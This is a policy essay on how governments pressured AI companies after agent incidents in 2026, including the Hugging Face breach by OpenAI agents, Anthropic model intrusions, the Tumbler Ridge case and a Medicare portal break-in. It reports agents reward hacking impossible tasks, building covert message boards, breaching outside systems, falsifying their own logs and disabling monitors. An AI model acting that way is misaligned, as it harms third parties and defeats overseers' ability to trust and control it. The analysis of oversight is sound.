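# Informal government pressure and formal rules in responding to frontier AI incidents

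## Kinds of government response and how to judge a fix

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions by itself, such as running code or using websites, to complete a task. During 2026, agents built by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other frontier AI companies (the firms that develop the most capable general-purpose models) broke into outsiders' computer systems, several of them during safety or security tests. These were incidents, meaning events in which an AI system caused harm or did something unauthorised that could have caused it. Governments responded with phone calls, public rebukes, summonses, negotiated promises, subpoenas, lawsuits and reporting laws. At one end of this range, officials ask, criticise or threaten without using any legal power to give orders, which Americans call jawboning. At the other end, a statute sets out what the company must do and the penalty for not doing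 it. Regulators of chemical plants and nuclear reactors faced the same choice between informal pressure and formal rules decades earlier, and much of the evidence on it comes from them.

### The company holds the evidence

A government that wants a repair after an agent failure first needs facts, and the developer has nearly all of them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of such failures into three groups. System factors come from how the developer built the agent, for example its training data or default instructions. Contextual factors come from the particular task, such as a web page with malicious text that hijacks the agent. Cognitive errors are the agent's own misreadings and bad decisions. To tell these apart, an investigator needs activity logs, system documentation, details of the tools the agent used and often its chain of thought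 (the text in which a model reasons before it acts). Developers and the businesses that deploy agents keep this material, and public incident databases usually lack it because they rely mostly on public information.

Even the company may struggle to explain an incident. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users. OpenAI said that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined badly. This was only a hypothesis, and an official without the logs would have had little evidence beyond the press statement.

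Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies now decide how, when and what to report after an agent breaks out, and that no US federal law clearly requires them to report at all. A government therefore has to get both information and repairs from companies, and a policy instrument that works for one may be useless for the other.

### The instruments in order of legal force

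A summons calls a company to appear before a minister or parliament and explain its actions. A subpoena is a demand, enforceable in court, for documents or testimony. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires. The table shows what usually applies, though details vary by country.

| Instrument | Who can use it | How fast it works | What it can compel | If the company refuses |
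|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public criticism or a private call | Any minister, official or legislator | Hours | Nothing | Bad publicity, perhaps a lost contract or a harsher law later |
| Summons | Ministers and parliamentary committees | Days to weeks | Attendance and answers where the body has that legal power; otherwise nothing | Embarrassment, or contempt proceedings where the summons is binding |
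| Voluntary commitment | A government that can bring companies to the table | Weeks to months | Nothing beyond what the company chose to promise, and no regulator can directly enforce that | Criticism; occasionally a consumer-protection suit over a deceptive promise |
| Subpoena or suit under general law | Prosecutors, attorneys general and some legislative committees; injured parties can also sue | Weeks for documents, often years for a judgment | Documents and testimony; damages or a court order if the suit succeeds | A court can punish defiance as contempt |
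| Reporting rule | A legislature passes it and a named authority receives the reports | Often a year or more to pass, then hours or days for each incident | A notice containing defined facts | Fines, provided the authority finds out |
| Order backed by penalties | A regulator with a statutory power | Days to months once the power exists | A particular repair, or the suspension of a product | Fines, court enforcement, loss of the right to sell |

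The speed column needs some care. A minister can telephone a company long before a legislature could pass a law, but only once the incident has come to light. Under an existing reporting rule, the deadline runs whether or not anyone outside the company has noticed the incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares legal deadlines in California and the European Union, which run from 24 hours to 15 days depending on the severity of the harm. The weak point of these rules is the reporting threshold, the degree or kind of harm at which the duty to report begins. Sidhu and colleagues note that most official definitions depend on harm that has already happened. They leave out near misses, events that caused no serious harm but exposed a failure that could have.

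"Informal" and "formal" are therefore the ends of a range, and some instruments are hard to place on it. A subpoena is formal, but an attorney general who serves one on an AI company may be relying on a consumer-protection or computer-crime law written before AI agents existed. The documents the company produces may show no breach of an AI-specific duty, because no such duty exists. Fischer and Presta give the example of the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, under which the government must prove that an attacker intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. When an agent acted by itself, it is hard to say who intended the access.

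The opposite mismatch also occurs. In October 2026, a White House task force said that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, although no clear federal reporting statute backed the demand (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Days later, three federal agencies published practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents. The practices were voluntary but about as detailed as a regulation. American officials who pressure companies in this way also face a constitutional limit when the pressure involves speech.

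The penalties at the bottom of the table tend to be lighter in practice than they look on paper. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that governance can reduce risk but never remove it, so regulators find it hard to justify severe punishment for an isolated failure. Many regulators also have enforcement policies that state or imply that a company that followed the official guidance need only remedy the failure for the future. This is an acceptable result for anyone who cares more about repairs than punishment, as long as someone makes sure the remedy happens.

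### Persuasion with a penalty behind it

The best-known account of how to combine soft and hard instruments is the enforcement pyramid, from Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. The regulator starts at the wide base by explaining a rule's purpose and asking for compliance. If that fails, it moves up to warning letters and civil penalties, and it uses criminal penalties or the loss of a licence only at the narrow top (Regulatory Frontlines, *Responsive regulation in practice*, 2020). When the company starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down.

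Some managers obey because they think it right, and a regulator who starts with punishment insults them and loses their good will. Others weigh their own interests and will exploit a regulator who only persuades. Officials cannot reliably tell which kind of manager they are dealing with, and the same manager may be both in one week, so it is sensible to try persuasion first while making clear that tougher measures can follow. Braithwaite emphasizes in *Responsive regulation* that the visible capacity to escalate motivates companies to solve problems cooperatively at the persuasion stage.

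The theory also explains why several moderate sanctions work better than one enormous one. A regulator that can only close a business will almost never do so, and the business knows this. An AI regulator that could only issue a public rebuke or ban a model would have the same problem after a breach that did little damage.

Early support for the theory was suggestive at best. Braithwaite and his colleagues studied ninety-six Australian regulatory agencies and found a group that had very large powers but hardly ever used them, such as a broadcasting tribunal that could take a station off the air. That fits the theory, but the data could not show whether those agencies got better results than the rest.

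Research on self-regulation gives a firmer test because it shows what companies do when nobody enforces their promises. The American chemical industry's trade association created a programme called Responsible Care in 1989, after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands and public trust in the industry collapsed. Every member had to adopt six codes containing more than a hundred management practices. But members set their own targets and assessed their own progress, and the association had expelled nobody for falling short. One board member described the approach as persuasion without the threat of punishment.

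In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox compared the emissions of members and non-members of a self-regulation programme up to 1996 and found that members improved no faster. Members improved more slowly in some estimates, but that difference was not statistically significant after controlling for fixed differences between firms, so "no benefit" is a safer reading than "harm". Dirtier companies were also more likely to belong. Meanwhile, the industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half, so a member could truthfully announce great progress even though members were doing no better than other firms. Similarly, if an AI company reports that its safeguards have improved since it signed a commitment, that does not show that the commitment caused the improvement.

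King and Lenox compare this with the nuclear power industry, whose association, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, has a much better reputation. The difference they stress is the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice gave the commission its private assessment of a member, and in one of those cases the commission ordered a shutdown. The comparison fits frontier AI imperfectly because nuclear operators faced little competition, while frontier AI companies, though also few, compete fiercely. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King adds that pressure to comply can come from campaigning organisations as well as from the threat of government regulation, and that the more successful programmes often have third parties check compliance.

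Short and Toffel (2010) found that organisations were more likely to keep a commitment to regulate themselves when they and their competitors were under heavy regulatory surveillance, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Ruvinsky's *Virtue or Else* summarises this as monitoring doing more than threats. Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* found that facilities that committed to regulate themselves later had fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution, but only if they had clean records. If these results carry over to AI, the least promising commitment is one that a government extracts by threatening a company with a record of violations and then does not monitor.

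### Five tests of a real fix

A real fix addresses the cause of an incident, passes an outsider's inspection and lasts after attention fades. A cosmetic fix is an apology, a promise or a visible gesture that leaves the cause in place or that nobody can check. Five tests help tell them apart: someone found the cause; the company made a specific change; an outsider checked it; the change lasted and the failure did not recur; and other companies learned from it.

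In a hypothetical case, an AI agent is reconciling a client's invoices when a supplier's computer system locks it out. The agent finds an administrator's password in an old log file, uses it to get in and finishes the job. After the supplier complains, the company apologises, deletes the password and promises stronger safeguards.

One test of a fix is whether anyone has found the cause of the incident. The stray password is only part of it. The agent may have mistaken the lockout for a technical fault when it was a refusal of access, and its training may have rewarded finishing the task regardless of obstacles. Even with the password removed, the same agent could look for another way in.

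The claim that "the agent stops and asks a person whenever a system refuses it access, and it can no longer read log files" is specific enough that someone could show it to be false, while "stronger safeguards" is too vague to test. Hoefer describes federal practices that are useful here: preserving the evidence, keeping logs that nobody can alter unnoticed, analysing the root cause, and strengthening the controls before the system runs again.

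King and Lenox's phrase "informed outsiders" is a good standard for the outside check, because the tester needs both access to the agent and independence from the company. The supplier has no access and the company's security team is not independent, so neither qualifies. A letter to a minister describing the change is also not enough. A proper check would give an independent tester the logs and the repaired agent, and let the tester lock the agent out in ways its developers had not rehearsed.

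It is hardest to establish whether a fix lasts, because companies replace their models often and a correction to one model may not carry over to the next. A year without reported incidents can also mean that nobody was looking. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. The real breaches of 2026 are only months old, so any judgment about whether their fixes will last is provisional.

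The last test is whether rival companies, on hearing of the case, searched their own logs for passwords and tried locking out their own agents. Outsiders often cannot tell whether they did. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement under which companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but notes that how it is implemented and used is unclear. The companies may be sharing useful lessons all the time, but a government cannot rely on their doing so.

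### A report to government is not itself a fix

Suppose the company in the invented case also notifies a regulator within three days, giving the date, the system and the likely cause. It has obeyed the law, but the agent is still running. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) describes improving systems to prevent repeat harms as a downstream use of reports, something people do with the information afterwards. Sidhu and colleagues say that collecting incident information does not in itself enable learning or reduce risk. Someone at the regulator has to read the report, ask for the logs and press for the repair, and a reporting rule may not give the regulator the power to do the last two.

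Companies' own reports can also leave out the most serious problems. The US Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy reduces or waives penalties for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations. According to *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), the typical violation disclosed under the policy was relatively minor. Disclosed violations were also more likely to concern reporting failures, and less likely to concern emissions, than those found through ordinary enforcement. AI companies have a similar reason to hold back because, as Hoefer points out, a candid account of what failed and what engineers knew is as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. The usual remedy is a safe harbour, which legally protects companies that report early and candidly, but the Audit Policy already offered a version of this and most of the violations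 disclosed were still minor.

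## The Hugging Face breach and the American investigations

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI admitted that its own agents had done it after escaping from an internal test of hacking skill. State attorneys general and members of Congress wrote letters, and in November California sued. OpenAI meanwhile announced a long list of changes, most of them before California opened its formal investigation.

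Most of the detail comes from two accounts published on 26 August: OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. A researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked with METR on its report.

### How a test became a break-in

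OpenAI was running its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into software through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. The company had switched off some of the safeguards it puts on its public models to measure the most its models could do. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without direct internet access, and OpenAI intended the agents to have no contact with one another.

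Many of the tasks had no solution, though ExploitGym's developers had not planned this. They estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be broken into in the specified way. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. When agents could not solve a task honestly, they looked for ways to cheat. In the process, they found they could leave messages for each other in an internal service that supplied software packages.

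METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on this improvised message board between 8 and 13 July, and more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents handed out assignments, shared tools and sometimes sacrificed their own tasks to gather information for the others. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face login credentials left exposed on the internet. By the following afternoon about 700 agents were attacking the platform, using the credentials and previously unknown software flaws. They ran code on dozens of its servers. Hugging Face said they also reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). About 95 per cent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which anyone can use.

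A few agents refused to take part and wrote in their chain of thought that the attack was unethical. Many others noted that it was outside their task and carried on. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and METR found that more than 90 per cent of them soon joined in.

Accounts differ on what the agents were looking for. In its first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said they were after the test's solutions. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they expected it to reject an answer obtained by the wrong route. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so breaking into another company did not raise the agents' scores. If the agents were stealing answers, OpenAI could hide the answers better. If they were trying to fool a scorer on tasks they could not do, the fix has to address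 impossible tasks and training that rewards a pass however the agent gets it.

### The warnings OpenAI missed

Agents had been leaving each other notes in the package service since 12 May. An internal team at OpenAI noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access later that month, but the leaders who handled the next security incident did not know about the board or understand its significance. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and responders traced it to agents using a message board to move through the network. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

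On 4 July the agents' traffic caused the package service to fail completely. OpenAI's security team blocked one known route to higher privileges, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the message board. The evaluations then resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board and a new way onto the internet.

This first repair was real security work, but it left the agents free to look for another route, as deleting the stray password did in the earlier invoice example. Nobody outside OpenAI knew about the problem yet, so no government could have pressed for a better repair.

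OpenAI says it discovered the wider problem on 19 July, when an alert about unusual credential activity led its staff to the agents. They connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. But California's attorney general says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it. The difference matters in court because the second version would mean that OpenAI's monitoring never caught the attack.

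Anthropic also disclosed, between 30 July and 9 September, four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these four cases, but judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Some OpenAI agents, by contrast, wrote plainly that they were attacking an outside company. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that METR had by then documented dozens of other incidents across all the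 major AI companies.

### Letters first, then a subpoena

On 23 July, within two days of OpenAI's admission, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and named the breach as an example of the danger. According to DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require large developers to have the technical means to throttle their systems. Introducing a bill imposes no duty, but companies can see from it what sort of duty might come.

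In early August, 15 Republican state attorneys general led by Iowa's Brenna Bird wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. They directed the company to preserve all material relating to the intrusion, including any other accounts or services that the agents had used (MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026)). Such a letter puts a company on notice that litigation is likely, and a judge can then penalize the company for destroying evidence, even though the letter is not a court order. The letter helps preserve evidence for a later investigation but does not itself fix the agents.

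The attorneys general had little information of their own. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* attributes the breach to an experimental model that OpenAI had "released", but OpenAI had said on 28 July that the model was an internal prototype, never meant for release. The error is minor, but the failure happened during testing, so repairs demanded on the basis of that error would have addressed the wrong stage of the process.

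Fifty-one House Democrats also sent letters, and the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer-protection agency, reportedly opened an investigation. Companies do not have to answer letters from individual members of Congress. The commission can compel them to produce documents, but its investigations are usually confidential, so outsiders may not learn for a long time whether it has asked for any.

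California went furthest, with its attorney general, Rob Bonta, announcing a formal investigation in early September. He said his office had been engaged with the incident from the start. Bonta already had some leverage over OpenAI. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico, he had cleared the company's corporate restructuring in 2025 under a binding agreement that required security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model.

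On 30 September Bonta served an investigative subpoena. In the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), he tied it to more than one incident arising from OpenAI's operations and models. The inquiry had grown beyond Hugging Face. He sued on 16 November.

### What California alleges and wants

Bonta filed the suit against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* contains two legal claims.

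One claim rests on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta argues that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure sandboxes and strong monitoring while breaking its internal policies. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint, reports, for example, the allegation that OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring called for in its Preparedness Framework, the company's published policy on severe risks. If a court accepts this argument, OpenAI's promise will have become enforceable because the company made it publicly, even though no AI law required it.

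The other claim is public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. Bonta reasons that an agent able to escape and attack strangers puts anyone with an internet-connected computer at risk.

Neither claim raises the problem of intent that Fischer and Presta found in the federal computer-crime statute, because Bonta does not have to show that anyone at OpenAI meant to break into Hugging Face. He rejects the idea of "rogue" AI altogether and says the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Whether California's AI-specific reporting law also applied to the breach is a separate question.

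He asks the court for an injunction, abatement of the nuisance, restitution and the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations. He also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The total penalty depends almost entirely on how a judge counts violations. If the judge counted each of eighty incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would come to $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. Counting every misled customer would produce a far larger sum, and California courts have counted that way in some consumer cases. The injunction matters more for fixing the underlying problems, because it could order specific changes to how OpenAI tests its models.

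Bonta says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua, citing the complaint, reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The two counts may use different definitions, and some of the undisclosed cases may be minor. Even so, the higher count is the clearest finding of the California investigation so far, and it had not appeared in two long public reports or months of voluntary disclosure.

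Bonta says OpenAI gave him little else. He accuses the company of thwarting the investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about. He says it answered his subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described selected incidents in general terms. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) opens with the obstruction allegation, which the court has not tested.

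OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes his list of what OpenAI had done since July: publishing technical and independent reports, strengthening safeguards, and creating a framework for recognising when agents depart from instructions. He also said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so. This last statement contradicts the obstruction charge in general terms but does not address the specific complaint about what OpenAI handed over.

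Bonta relies partly on OpenAI's own publications, including its October admission that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. This reliance may discourage candid reports, as Hoefer warned, but the gap between 27 and 80 suggests that voluntary candour was limited well before anyone sued.

### What preceded what

| Date in 2026 | Outside pressure | What OpenAI did or announced |
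|---|---|---|
| 5–8 July | None | Blocked one route, removed credentials, rebuilt the package service |
| 16 July | Hugging Face made the breach public | |
| 19–21 July | | Began stopping the test runs, admitted its role, tightened infrastructure settings, reported a flaw to the software's vendor |
| 23 July | AI Kill Switch Act introduced | |
| 28–29 July | | Said it had locked away the research model; announced the work with METR and Redwood |
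| Early August | Preservation letter from 15 attorneys general | |
| 26 August | METR published its report | Published its own report, with new rules on isolation, monitoring and escalation |
| Early September | California announced its investigation | |
| 25 September | | Announced a pause in training its most capable models |
| 30 September | California served its subpoena | |
| 1 October | | Ended the pause |
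| 16 November | California sued | Defended the steps it had already taken |

The July measures cannot be a response to the attorneys general, who had not yet written. The August package came about three weeks after their letter, but OpenAI had already promised a technical report on 21 July and settled terms with METR on 29 July. OpenAI gives two separate reasons for the new safeguards, the incident and the abilities of its forthcoming Astra model. On that account, some of the changes might have come anyway.

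METR's influence is also hard to isolate. OpenAI says that METR's findings informed its report, but the two documents came out on the same day, and METR had not examined the planned repairs. METR is therefore more likely to have influenced OpenAI's account of what went wrong than the repairs it planned.

Government pressure may still have helped, since on Braithwaite's theory a power to escalate can work before anyone uses it. OpenAI knew that Bonta could sue, that Hugging Face had already made the breach public, and that the European Union imposed its own reporting duty. Any of these might have sped up the August changes, and the dates don't show which did. But the dates do rule out the subpoena and the lawsuit as causes of the main repairs.

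Headwaters Wire, citing the complaint, reports that the September pause began five days before the subpoena and ended one day after it. OpenAI had already suspended some training over the summer, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. The September pause might have been a response to California or to something the company found in its own systems. OpenAI could have fixed a particular fault in six days, but that was too little time to show that the fix worked.

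### What METR could and could not examine

METR's team spent six days at OpenAI, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps in this set, OpenAI invited it back and gave it a much larger one. The team eventually had about 1,300 transcripts with unedited chains of thought, covering most of the relevant activity. METR took no payment, but its analysis used free access to OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000.

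The invited investigator quickly got a great deal of information, far more than California says it obtained with a subpoena, but OpenAI set the limits of the review. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked for a review of 7 to 13 July only. METR gives the formal window as 26 June to 13 July, but almost everything it read dated from 7 July or later. The review therefore left out the message boards of May and most of June, and the week after 13 July, when agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

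The agreement listed seven questions about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid it, how they worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question to be included. METR did not assess the company's safeguards, internal investigation or planned repairs. It also did not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training, although it had just published a call for independent investigations of that subject. OpenAI could redact anything not already public. METR says that, apart from passages it marks, the company removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. One marked passage concerned how the main research model was trained and used, which is where an investigator looking for the cause would want to start.

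The evidence had weaknesses that no contract could have fixed. Agents had learned to falsify parts of the record of their own actions. METR found falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, and these all appeared to be small trials. There was so much material that the team had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR caught it making mistakes and judging other agents too charitably, and could not rule out that it had lied.

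A commenter on the forum LessWrong, replying to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, accused OpenAI of imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent inquiry. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates air crashes, and a law to require it after severe incidents if companies would not agree. METR's answer is, in effect, that treating a company harshly after it grants access will discourage others from granting it. METR admits that this worry affected its judgment in drafting and redacting the report, but it stands by the findings. Both points are fair, but METR's worry is also a reason not to let the company under investigation set the terms of access. OpenAI and Anthropic have since made more regular arrangements for outside assessors to work inside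 the companies.

### The repairs against the five tests

OpenAI has partly identified the cause. It found that agents cheated for reward, would not give up on impossible tasks, communicated without authorisation, and were ready to adopt other agents' goals. It also found that the monitors that read chains of thought on many other projects were not running on these evaluations. The reasons for the agents' behaviour are less certain. OpenAI believes that the secret communication grew out of training agents to work in teams, and says that rewarding a model for probing its surroundings "may have contributed". METR had no mandate to check either explanation.

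Some of the announced changes are specific enough that someone could tell if OpenAI broke them. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, staff did the opposite when they saw the warning and let the evaluation run. Other changes are much vaguer. OpenAI says it "is implementing" more isolated sandboxes and "is building" towards automatic shutdown, which could both remain true for years without the work being finished.

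No outsider is publicly known to have checked that these changes work, though the security firm CrowdStrike helped OpenAI confirm what had happened. OpenAI reports that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it had used hindsight from this incident to improve those monitors, so the result is weak evidence that they would catch the next one. An independent tester could test this with a new set of impossible tasks. A California court might eventually order something like this if Bonta wins and asks for it.

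Early signs are mixed on whether the repairs will last. OpenAI has reported no second attack on the scale of the first, but its October disclosure that agents had disabled their monitoring is troubling because so much of the August package depends on monitoring. Bonta also cites a paper OpenAI published a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. The July agents made little effort to disguise their reasoning, and monitoring that reasoning works only if later agents don't disguise it either.

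Other organisations have learned from the incident. Hugging Face closed the routes the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its credentials. OpenAI reported the flaws in the package software to its vendor, so a patch could also protect the vendor's other customers. Every rival can use the published reports to decide what to look for in its own logs. Anthropic's first disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's. Anthropic may have gone back through its records on hearing the news, but the timing would also fit two companies running similar tests and making similar mistakes in the same summer.

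## Summonses in Canada and Australia

California can serve a subpoena on OpenAI because the company has its headquarters there, while Canada and Australia had to deal with it from abroad. Politicians in both countries called OpenAI in to explain itself, and each time it sent senior staff and made promises. The Canadian case began in February 2026, five months before the Hugging Face breach, and concerned a person who had used ChatGPT. The Australian case concerned an agent that broke into a government website during OpenAI's training and testing.

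### Canada after the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over violent conversations but had not told the police. Its rule at the time was to contact police only about a credible and imminent threat, and staff decided the conversations did not meet that standard. When the ban became public later in February, Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, called OpenAI's safety staff to Ottawa.

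The summons was not binding, so Solomon could not have fined OpenAI for staying away or ordered it to hand over the account's history. But he could threaten legislation, and a company with many Canadian customers had good reason to attend. OpenAI later promised to refer more cases to the police, including some without signs of an imminent attack. It also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who open new accounts, as the shooter had done.

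In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents did something the company did not want, and its monitoring missed it. In the Canadian case, OpenAI noticed the user, and its staff then decided whether to call the police. A company can quickly rewrite its policy on when to call the police. To check the change, an outsider would need to know how many accounts staff had flagged, how many they had referred, and what was in some of those they had not.

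By September it was clear that the summons had brought out little information. The American magazine Mother Jones published details of the shooter's alleged conversations with ChatGPT, in which the chatbot vividly described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom (Karadeglija, *AI minister not aware of specifics of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT interactions*, 2026). Solomon's office said he had not known about these specific conversations and that the article raised serious questions about how OpenAI had responded to warning signs. Vennavally-Rao reports in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (2026) that the journalist had also learned that ChatGPT taught the shooter how to get around its safeguards, and that he was still trying to get answers from the company.

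If that account is right, Solomon had been negotiating over only part of the problem. Calling the police sooner may catch a dangerous user, but it would not stop a chatbot from helping people get around its own limits. He would have needed the transcripts to know to ask about the chatbot's behavior too.

In July, British Columbia hired law firms in Vancouver and California to explore its legal options (Global News, *B.C. government pursues legal action against OpenAI after Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*). On 21 September its attorney general, Niki Sharma, announced a lawsuit in California and said that OpenAI had refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026). Such a refusal can be proper, for example because of privacy law or a continuing police investigation. But a party to a lawsuit can ask a judge to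 order OpenAI to hand over the records, which Solomon could not do.

According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026), the province also alleges in its suit that OpenAI never delivered the safety reforms it had promised, despite Sam Altman's public apologies. The allegation comes from an opponent in court, and OpenAI could answer much of it by publishing its referral figures.

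In late September, seven months after the summons, Sharma, the B.C. attorney general, said she had asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

### How the agent got into the Medicare portal

An agency called Services Australia runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model by having it answer research questions from published statistics. The model lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. One question was how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, quotes the company as saying that the model had difficulty finding the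 figures and "took actions that we had not authorised it to take".

The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a national statistics agency. It then turned to Services Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, where it found that the server would carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, with no account or password. It read program files and settings, listed other files, and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the agent saw anyone's medical records.

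News reports date the break-in to either 18 or 19 June, and both are correct. It happened between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

The incidents at the three other Australian sites listed in OpenAI's apology were less alarming. In New South Wales, the model used credentials supplied by a public crime-mapping tool. In Victoria, agents found an exposed access key for a health reporting system, and OpenAI said it was unclear how much of the system's information should have been open to them. The material from the Institute of Health and Welfare appears to have been public already. Four days after the apology, OpenAI disclosed a breach of another agency that was not on the list (ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026)).

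Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor. But the agent had run commands on a government server while looking for statistics on skin cream to answer a harmless research question, and someone with worse intentions could have used the same access to do much more.

### How long OpenAI waited

Accounts of the delay range from a few weeks to almost three months, mainly because their starting dates differ. The government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament on 23 November at a senator's request, and these resolve most of the discrepancy. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, and the company emailed Services Australia at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September.

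The government therefore heard about the break-in 83 days after it happened. As far as the documents show, OpenAI did not notice what its agent had done for the first 54 days. It then knew for at least 29 days without telling the agency. Services Australia confirmed the flaw in mid-September, which some reports wrongly give as the date of OpenAI's notice.

For those 29 days, OpenAI knew of a way to run commands on a government server without a password, and the people responsible for the server did not. Anyone else who found the flaw could have used it in the meantime.

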